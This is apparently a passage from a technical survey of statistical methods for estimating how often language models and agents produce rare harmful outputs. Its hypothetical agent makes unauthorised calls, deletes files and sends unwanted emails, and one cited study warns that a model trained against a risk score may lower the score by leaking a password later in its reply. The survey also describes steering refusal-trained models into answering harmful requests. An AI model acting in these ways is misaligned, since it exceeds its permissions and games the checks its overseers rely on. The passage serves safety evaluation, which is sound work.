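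A thousand draws give about 100 hits, all deletions, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The estimated rate is one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million. The estimate's relative standard error is only 9.5%, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million and misses the true rate.

The usual precaution is to mix in some of the original model, so that no output is impossible. If each draw has a one in ten chance of coming from the original, the estimate becomes unbiased again, but no single run comes close to the true rate. An email now appears in only one draw in a million, so 999 runs out of 1,000 contain none and still give an estimate of about one in a million. The remaining run contains an email with a weight of 10, which raises its estimate to 1%, about 900 times too high.

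A small standard error from importance sampling therefore can't serve as an upper bound on the rate. Only about 100 of the mixture's 1,000 draws come from the original model. For the kinds of hit that the altered part never produces, those 100 draws can only rule out a combined rate above about 3%, without further assumptions. A thousand direct samples with no hits would have lowered that limit to 0.3%.

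Dividing the reweighted estimate by 20 gives a valid 95% lower bound on the true rate, however erratic the weights. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true rate, so it can be 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. The bound still holds even if the proposal misses some hits.

### Warning signs in the weights

The first check is whether a few hits carry most of the total weight. The effective sample size of weighted hits is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 hits have a weight of 1/10,000 and one has a weight of 1/100, that one supplies about half the estimate, and the 100 hits are worth about four equally weighted ones. An estimate that stays low and then jumps as draws accumulate has the same problem.

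If the proposal can produce every output, the weights of all draws, hits and misses together, should average 1. An average far below 1 means the draws have missed outputs that hold a large share of the original model's probability.

Neither check would have caught the missing emails. All 100 deletions have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 100. The emails make up only 1/100,000 of the original model's outputs, so leaving them out only lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.99999.

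To find such a gap, testers need hits from another source, such as an incident report, an earlier version of the agent or a differently built proposal. They can then compute each known hit's weight under the current proposal. A real email call would have an infinite weight under the pure deletion proposal and a weight of 10 under the mixture, where the deletions have weights near 1/100,000. If two proposals give very different estimates, the lower one is usually less trustworthy, because missing a kind of hit lowers the estimate in most runs.

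### Harrison's p-value

The engineer's test can use a proposal too, and there the weight of a known output gives more than a warning. Harrison (2010), in *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling*, counts the observed output at its own weight, as the add-one rule counts it as one. With m draws from a proposal, the p-value is

p = [w(observed) + sum of the weights of the exceedances] / (m + 1).

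If the proposal is the tested model itself, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to (b+1)/(m+1). A second version divides by the total weight of all m + 1 outputs instead, so it can be used when the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

Suppose the engineer draws 999 outputs from a proposal that favours high scores, and 99 of them score at least as high as the logged output. If these 99 and the logged output each have a weight of 1/10,000, the p-value is 100 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The add-one rule would need at least 99,999 direct draws to give a p-value that low.

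The proof extends the rank argument by first treating all m + 1 outputs as draws from the proposal, sorted from the highest score to the lowest. If there are no ties and the output in place k is the observed one, its p-value is the total weight of the first k outputs divided by m + 1. The outputs whose p-values would be at or below a are therefore the first few, and their total weight divided by m + 1 is at most a. Under the null hypothesis, the observed output comes from the tested model instead of the proposal, and weighting each output that could be the observed one by w corrects for this. The chance of a false alarm is then the average of that total weight divided by m + 1, so it is at most a.

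The proposal must be able to produce every output that the tested model can, and the engineer must choose it without looking at the observed output, so they can't read the log first and build a proposal that produces similar text. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) restates the other conditions: the draws must be independent and come from a known proposal, and the weights must be known. If all these conditions hold, the p-value is valid for any m, even if the weights have infinite variance.

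A proposal that neglects some kind of output reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms. For example, if the observed output has a weight of 50, its p-value with 999 draws is at least 0.05. If the output has a tiny weight and few draws score as high, the p-value can be small mainly because the output resembles the proposal. The engineer should therefore choose a proposal that represents a change worth detecting.

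Harrison tried the method on 10,000 simulated data sets, ten of which had a real effect, with a Bonferroni correction. With 100 draws per data set, importance sampling without the extra weight made 1,903 false discoveries. Adding the weight eliminated them, and the test found six of the ten real effects. The add-one rule with ordinary shuffles found nothing even with 10,000 shuffles per data set, because its p-values couldn't get small enough. Allowing for the standard error instead of adding the weight still left 585 false discoveries with 100 draws, because the estimated standard errors were unreliable. Harrison also warns that close agreement between the p-values with and without the extra weight doesn't show that there are enough draws, since both can be far from the truth.

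### Steering a model towards its own rare outputs

Research on language models began with a slightly different rate, in which all the randomness comes from the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) sampled random inputs, always took the model's most likely next token, and asked how often it would be a particular rare token. Their models had only one, two or four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method they tested 65,536 model calls.

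Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods sample inputs more often if they raise the model's internal score for the target token. One adjusts each position of the input separately, while the other uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. Importance sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal activity both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation. But raw estimates were often zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to bring them close to the true rates, which a tester who doesn't know those rates can't do.

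In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate for a fixed prompt, as the company's testers do. They first sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

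A language model graded these answers, and the count of requests with at least one harmful answer is very sensitive to its mistakes. If every answer were safe but the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 63% of requests would still appear to have a harmful answer. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the grader makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's refusals.

Angell and colleagues build a proposal with *activation steering*. They average the model's internal activity separately over examples it refuses and examples it answers, then use the difference to push the model towards answering while it writes. Stronger steering produces more hits but makes them less like the original model's own, so Angell and colleagues limit it in two ways. They mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, and they switch entirely to the original model after a chosen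 number of tokens.

The handover matters because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 tokens, 1 + v is about e^5, or 148, so a proposal with a 10% hit rate needs about 148,000 draws for a relative standard error of 10%. If the original model takes over after 20 tokens, the later ratios are all exactly 1, and about 1,100 draws are enough.

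They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, mixture and handover point that best approximate the ideal proposal, then apply those settings to every request. Their estimates from 500 to 1,000 draws mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, which took 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method also did at least as well as direct sampling in tests for flattery and invented facts, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

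The comparison is weakest at the rates people need the method for. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference sample contains one hit on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference sample had no hits. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, about 90% of reference samples have no hits, and each of the rest gives a rate at least ten times too high. At such rates, the gain could be larger than 20 or the estimates could be badly wrong, and this comparison would not show either.

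Their estimates also varied greatly with the wording of a request. They had another model write 25 harmless rephrasings of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed that the rephrasings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A tester with a limited budget may learn more from trying more wordings than from measuring the rate for one wording precisely.

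### Stories rewritten by a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues leave the model unaltered. They estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, writes something very hard to read. They score difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences.

They sample from *tilted* distributions, in which a story's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(s × score) and rescaled. With a tilt of s = 1, each extra point makes a story about 2.7 times as common relative to the rest. No one can draw from such a distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain:

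1. Cut the current story at some point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Accept the new version or keep the old one, by a rule that favours higher scores just enough to match the tilt.
3. Repeat, and record the stories along the way.

They run chains at several tilts and combine all the samples with MBAR, a method from computational chemistry. The original probability of a story cancels out of its weight, so the weight depends only on the story's score and one unknown scaling constant for each tilt. MBAR solves for all the constants together by requiring the samples from every tilt to be consistent. They use the bootstrap to put confidence intervals on the rates.

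The result depends on the chains having mixed, just as a p-value from a chain does. It also depends on a score that rises gradually, as readability does. If almost every rewrite scores zero and a hit scores one, the score can't guide the chain until it reaches a hit by chance. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of practical concern are closer to yes or no, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't.

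### Splitting and merging partial outputs

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists have used since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Every token comes from the original model. The gain comes from abandoning some unpromising outputs halfway and continuing the promising ones several times:

1. Start N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
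2. Let the original model extend each of them by a set number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial outputs into bins by how likely they seem to become hits.
4. Give each bin a quota of places, usually the same for every bin. Fill the places by drawing from the partial outputs in that bin, with replacement and with chances proportional to their weights. Share the bin's total weight equally among its places.
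5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the hits.

Suppose the testers run 1,000 copies of the agent on the folder-tidying prompt, and after 50 tokens ten of them have begun to discuss changing permissions. These ten go into one bin, with a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 go into a second. The testers then resample each bin to 500 partial outputs, dividing the bin's weight equally among them, so each output in the first bin has a weight of 0.00002. If five of those end in an unauthorised call and none in the second bin do, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 direct samples would have had only about a 10% chance of containing a hit.

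The estimate is unbiased because step 4 changes no partial output's expected weight. A partial output of weight w, in a bin with total weight W and c places, fills cw/W places on average. Each place has weight W/c, so the expected total is still w. Since the original model also writes every continuation, the expected total weight of the hits is the same as in direct sampling. This holds for any bins, even random ones, but good bins reduce the variance.

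But copies of one partial output share an opening, so their hits aren't independent. If the five unauthorised calls all come from one of the original ten, they provide little more evidence than a single observation.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. For one opening, direct sampling of about a million stories gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. This rate is based on only 13 hits, so its relative error is about 28%. Each method then had repeated runs of 14,336 samples each. The best bins grouped partial stories first by the model's internal activity and then, once there was enough text to judge, by a toxicity score. The table also includes Angell and colleagues' method and *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which learns to adjust the model's token probabilities during generation. The row for direct sampling is calculated from the reference rate.

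| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Weighted ensemble, internal activity then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 13% |

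The best version had about half the variance of direct sampling, so it was as precise as direct sampling with a little over twice as many samples. The other methods in the table had higher variance than direct sampling would have had, though most returned zero far less often. Even the best version's standard deviation is larger than the rate itself. Although the method is unbiased, a single run's estimate can easily be several times too high or too low, and about one run in 30 still returns zero.

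On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than the steered proposal did in each of the three categories that Liu and colleagues discuss in most detail. But the rates in those categories were between 0.25% and 3.8%. For the disinformation request, at 2.6%, direct sampling with the 1,024 samples allowed per run would have given about 27 hits, so these results provide little evidence about much rarer behaviour in models of that size.

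The method's clearest advantage appeared when the definition of a hit changed after sampling. With a lower toxicity threshold, the true rate for another opening rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The steered proposal had been built for the stricter definition. Its samples gave almost the right rate under that definition, but a rate 58% too low under the new one. Like the proposal that deleted files and sent no emails, it rarely produced the outputs that the new definition added. Three of the weighted-ensemble versions were within about 2% of the reference, because their samples were not aimed at one definition.

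### Checking the methods against known rates

A trustworthy check requires true rates measured with far more than 10,000 samples, so Xun and colleagues used the 50 million responses they had collected per prompt. They chose 21 tasks with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 from the pairs of prompt and behaviour they had measured well, taking the rarest, the median and the most common for each behaviour.

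A proposal passes their test if at least 10% of its outputs are hits and each output takes no more compute than two ordinary ones. They then measure how closely its hits resemble the original model's, using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D. For each of the original model's hits, they calculate the ratio of how common it is among the original's hits to how common it is among the proposal's. D is the average logarithm of this ratio over the original model's hits, and it is zero for a perfect match. An accurate estimate of the rate needs about e^D/g draws, where g is the proposal's hit rate. If g is 10%, a D of 5 requires about 1,500 draws. A D of 10 requires about 220,000, more than twice the 100,000 that the same formula gives for direct sampling at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

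None of the methods tested took little compute and also produced hits similar to the original model's. Writing system prompts that encourage the behaviour, or steering the model, took little compute, but the hits stayed far from the original's no matter how much compute went into choosing the prompt or steering. In a task about profanity, the original model's hits were ordinary explanations of a phrase that happened to contain a swear word, while the steered model's were strings of broken words that included one. For the best single system prompt in that task, D was about 25, so an accurate estimate would have taken at least 80 billion draws.

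Training the model on its own real hits worked better, and matched the methods that use less compute after about a million model runs per task. Its estimates were the most accurate of any method, but with around four million runs they were still wrong by a factor of about four on average. Three-quarters of those runs sampled the original model to find hits for training. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, those three million samples would contain about 30 hits, and counting them would give the rate with a relative error of 18%, which is better than the trained model's estimate. The trained model may still be useful for generating more examples to study.

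The errors were also mostly underestimates. Xun and colleagues estimated each rate from 960 draws. By the e^D/g rule, some of the passing proposals needed fewer draws than that, and their median estimate was only 7% too low. About 72% of the passing proposals needed more. These mostly gave rates that were too low, by a larger factor the further 960 fell short of the number needed.

These results are less favourable to steering than Angell and colleagues' own, partly, perhaps, because refusal is unusually easy to steer. Steering always reached the 10% hit rate for profanity and Chinese characters but never for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT, although these behaviours occur at similar rates. The benchmark's reference samples are also 5,000 times larger, so it can expose errors that the earlier comparison couldn't. It does support Angell and colleagues' choice to mix a proposal with the original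 model and switch to the original partway through. This brought the hits closer to the original model's for every method that Xun and colleagues combined with it.

The benchmark gives each method only a yes or no for each output, and it does not test weighted ensembles or Dorman and colleagues' chains. Xun and colleagues also tried two behaviours that need a language model as judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 50. Every method did worse, although both behaviours occurred more than once in 5,000 responses. D adds up over the tokens of a response, so estimation is harder still for an agent that writes thousands of tokens before its one unauthorised call.

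## Extrapolating from commoner outputs to rarer ones

Reweighting needs a proposal whose hits resemble the original model's, and testers may not have one. They can instead measure something more common than the behaviour, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve to where they have no samples. This usually gives an estimate above zero even when the behaviour never appears in the samples, but the estimate is only right if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

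### Fitting a curve to the highest baseline scores

With 999 baseline draws, the engineer can't get an add-one p-value below 0.001. Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, get smaller p-values from the same number of draws by using the sizes of the scores as well as their ranks.

They choose a threshold near the top of the baseline. We can call the scores above it the *tail scores*. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and other rare values, says that for many distributions and a high enough threshold, tail scores follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. The chance that a tail score is more than y above the threshold is then

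(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how spread out the tail scores are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly they thin out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that stops at a highest possible score, −σ/ξ above the threshold. If t of the m baseline draws are tail scores and the observed output is y above the threshold, then

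p = (t/m) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Knijnenburg and colleagues use the curve only when fewer than ten baseline draws score as high as the observed output. They fit it to the 250 highest scores and test whether it fits well. If it doesn't, they drop the lowest ten scores and try again. They want as many as 250 because small errors in σ and ξ greatly change the curve far beyond the data.

They tried the method on distributions with known tails and recorded how many draws it needed to settle near the right answer. Their standard for "near" was fairly loose. For a p-value of one in a million, it allowed half of the repeated runs to be wrong by more than a factor of four.

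| True p-value | Counting | Tail fit, normal | Tail fit, exponential | Tail fit, log-normal | Tail fit, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 840 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 260,000 | 62,000 | 30,000 | 21,000 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 1 million | 560,000 | 230,000 | 33,000 | 1,500 |

The tails get heavier from left to right, and the heavier the tail, the fewer draws the fit needs compared with counting. In the first three rows, the fit for a normal distribution still needs between about a quarter and two-thirds as many draws as counting. The engineer's 999 draws would be too few even for a p-value of 0.001, unless the scores had a tail as heavy as the Cauchy's. The genetics program *eQTLMAPT* extrapolated much further, producing p-values down to one in 100 million from 1,000 shuffles.

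### Two curves through the same ten scores

Suppose the engineer fits the curve to only the ten highest baseline scores, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 9, 12, 16 and 21 points above the threshold. The logged output is 38 points above it.

The ten excesses have a mean of 8 and a variance of 42.7. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* gives simple formulas for fitting the curve from these two numbers. With the sign of ξ used here, they are

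ξ = (1 − mean²/variance)/2 and σ = mean × (1 + mean²/variance)/2.

A generalized Pareto fit to the ten scores above the threshold gives ξ = −0.25 and σ = 10, so the tail stops 40 points above the threshold. The p-value is (10/999) × (1 − 38/40)^4, or about 1 in 16 million. An exponential tail with the same mean gives (10/999) × e^(−38/8), or about 1 in 11,500, which is 1,400 times larger. We can't tell from these scores which tail is right, because they are only about 1.5 times as probable under the bounded tail as under the exponential one.

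Using more tail scores helps, but the p-value can still be far off. With t tail scores and a true shape near zero, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 1/√t, or 0.06 when t is 250. Suppose the engineer fits the top 250 of 10,000 draws, the true tail is exponential, and the logged output's true tail probability is one in a million. If the fitted mean is correct, the p-value is about 1 in 86 million when the estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, and about 1 in 150,000 when it is one standard error too high.

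The bounded curve also gives a p-value of exactly zero to any output more than 40 points above the threshold. But if the tail is really exponential, an unchanged system produces such an output about once in 15,000 checks.

*permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by forcing the fitted tail to end beyond the observed score, with a safety margin. Its p-values were accurate in simulations of two standard tests, but the size of the margin can change them greatly. If the logged output were 45 points above the threshold and the curve kept its mean of 8, the p-value would be about 1 in 8 billion with a tail ending at 46 points and about 1 in 18 million with one ending at 50. Peschel and colleagues tuned their margin rule in simulations, and nobody knows whether it suits the scores of an AI grader.

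None of these fitted p-values has the add-one guarantee, which relies only on the ranks of the scores. They also depend on the distances between scores, so their false-alarm rates depend on the true tail of the score distribution, including the part nobody has sampled.

A goodness-of-fit test checks the curve only where there are scores. The engineer can check a little further into the tail by fitting the curve to 999 draws and using it to predict how many of 20,000 new draws will exceed some high score. This gives some evidence about tail probabilities near 1 in 10,000 but very little about those near 1 in a million. A report should give the add-one p-value first and describe the fitted one as an estimate that assumes a particular tail shape.

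### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries instead of scores. They measure how often the model answers each test query, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*, and use these rates to forecast the highest rate in a larger set. A model may refuse all 1,000 test queries when each is asked once, even though it would answer one of them 1% of the time. A larger set will probably include queries with higher rates still, and these often account for much of the risk.

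They first convert each rate p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit. They then assume that among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

In terms of rates, this means −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of n. Suppose the highest rate is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast for the highest rate is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

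Fitting a straight line again means assuming an exponential tail, here on the ψ scale. Fixing ξ at zero makes the forecast steadier than estimating ξ would, but the forecast will be wrong if the real tail bends. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to only the ten highest scores and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence by multiplying token probabilities, which requires no sampling. They forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100 to 1,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one hit among up to 500,000 queries, each answered once, and the share of queries whose rate for a key word in the harmful answer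 would exceed a threshold. The table gives their average log-scale errors as factors and compares the straight line with a log-normal model fitted to all the test queries.

| Forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Chance of at least one hit | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |

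The straight line is much better than the alternative, but its average error of 47 is still large. About 72% of its forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten, so some very large errors are raising the average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

They also ran a smaller experiment in which they estimated each rate by sampling 100 to 500 outputs per query and checking each for a keyword. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest rate in the test set. These behaviours were not very rare, though, since a few hundred samples per query were enough to measure them.

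Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They suggest that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast over that distance.

### Queries that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast assumes the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and the test set contains the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. A test set drawn from the right source can still miss those queries. If one query in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a million deployed queries will contain about a hundred.

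They divide the forecast error by cause. If the test set is missing a rare kind of query, the forecast is too low. A bend in the tail can make it too high or too low. The remaining error is random noise, which the usual way of fitting the line biases upwards. This method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its rarity, averaged on a log scale, is one in 1,780. The line is therefore usually too steep and the forecast too high, which may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts overestimated the risk.

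On real prompts, by contrast, forecasts were too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability, over a larger set of prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was nearly two orders of magnitude too low for a set only eight times larger.

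Their remedy is to train the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

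Testers can check the forecast without retraining the model by holding back part of the test set. They should hold back whole kinds of query, because rephrasings of one request are clustered. Angell and colleagues randomly divided their 7,725 rephrased requests and used 30% to predict the worst rates in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but each request had 25 rephrasings, so almost every request would have appeared in both parts. The second part was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. The check is therefore weak evidence that the forecast would work for a new kind of request or a much larger deployment.

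### A path from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, estimates how often a model shows a rare behaviour on a single prompt. It needs a variant of the model in which the behaviour is common, such as one altered so that it rarely refuses. At each token, the method blends the two models' scores for possible next tokens. The tester measures the behaviour's rate at several blends where it is common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the original model.

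In a test on a small open model, this method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also outperformed importance sampling, but the comparison covered only a simple form that drew whole answers from the variant.

But the test measured how well the method ranked prompts. All the prompts were harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and the task was to tell those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it wouldn't. The ranking would have been the same if every estimated rate had been 100 times too low, so the 30-fold saving doesn't show that the rates were accurate. When the method had too few hits to fit a line, it returned a preset rate of one in a million. This happened for fewer than one prompt in 100 and hardly affects a ranking, but publishing the preset rate as a measurement would be misleading.

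The method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the original model. The earlier example of unwanted emails (once in 100,000 outputs) and wrongful deletions (once in a million) would also produce a wrong estimate here if the variant only deleted files. Hits along most of the path would be deletions, and extending the line would give an estimate of one in a million, 11 times below the true total. Emails would outnumber deletions only near the original model, where both are too rare to appear in a few hundred samples.

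A tester can leave out the measured blends nearest the original model and see whether the line fitted to the rest predicts them. Comparing the estimates with direct counts, on prompts where the output is common enough to count, is a stronger check. Neither check would reveal the emails unless the direct sample was large enough to contain some.

### Tail shapes that didn't hold up

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the shape ξ can distinguish models that look alike on simpler measures. Four open models each continued 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each continuation for toxicity. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five conditions that a pair of models had to meet:

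1. Their average scores are nearly equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenths are nearly equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 tail scores.
4. The generalised Pareto curve passes a goodness-of-fit test for both.
5. Neither estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

The two models would then count as different if their confidence intervals for ξ didn't overlap and their estimates differed by more than 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes at least 1,570 tail scores per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the top 5% of scores count as the tail.

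Checking the conditions revealed three false positives. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The curve passed the goodness-of-fit test each time, but there were only 100 tail scores. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

A second error came from the classifier's scale. Detoxify's scores can't go above 1, and the scores of very toxic texts cluster just below that limit. The curve fitted to these scores gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests extremely heavy tails, and failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the top 1% as the tail, the curve now fitted all four models, and ξ was between −0.18 and 0. A grader that gives marks out of 100 could cause the same problem.

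The third came from the choice of threshold. With the top 3% as the tail, one pair of models differed by 0.139 and met every requirement except stability. No pair qualified at the four other thresholds Zhou tried. Someone who tried only the top 3% could have published the difference as a discovery.

No pair of models passed. Zhou also rescored the texts by how improbable they were under another language model. This scale has no upper limit, but the curve failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold tried. The highest scores came from odd material such as computer code and website boilerplate, and there was no reason to expect a single smooth curve to fit it. The claim that tail shape adds information therefore failed under both scoring methods.

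This is weaker evidence that tail shapes never differ. Only one pair was similar enough on the simpler measures to test the claim, and its estimates differed by 0.095, just under the limit. Zhou's rule would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, even with about 1,500 tail scores per model. The final comparison used the top 1% of scores, a threshold chosen after seeing the data. This left about 300 tail scores per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. Zhou doesn't claim that these curves are useless for language models, and says the protocol has yet to confirm a real difference on actual model outputs.

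The first and third errors matter even more for extrapolation than for comparing models, because the effect of a small error in ξ grows with distance from the data. An engineer who uses a fitted p-value should at least refit at several thresholds and report the full range of results.
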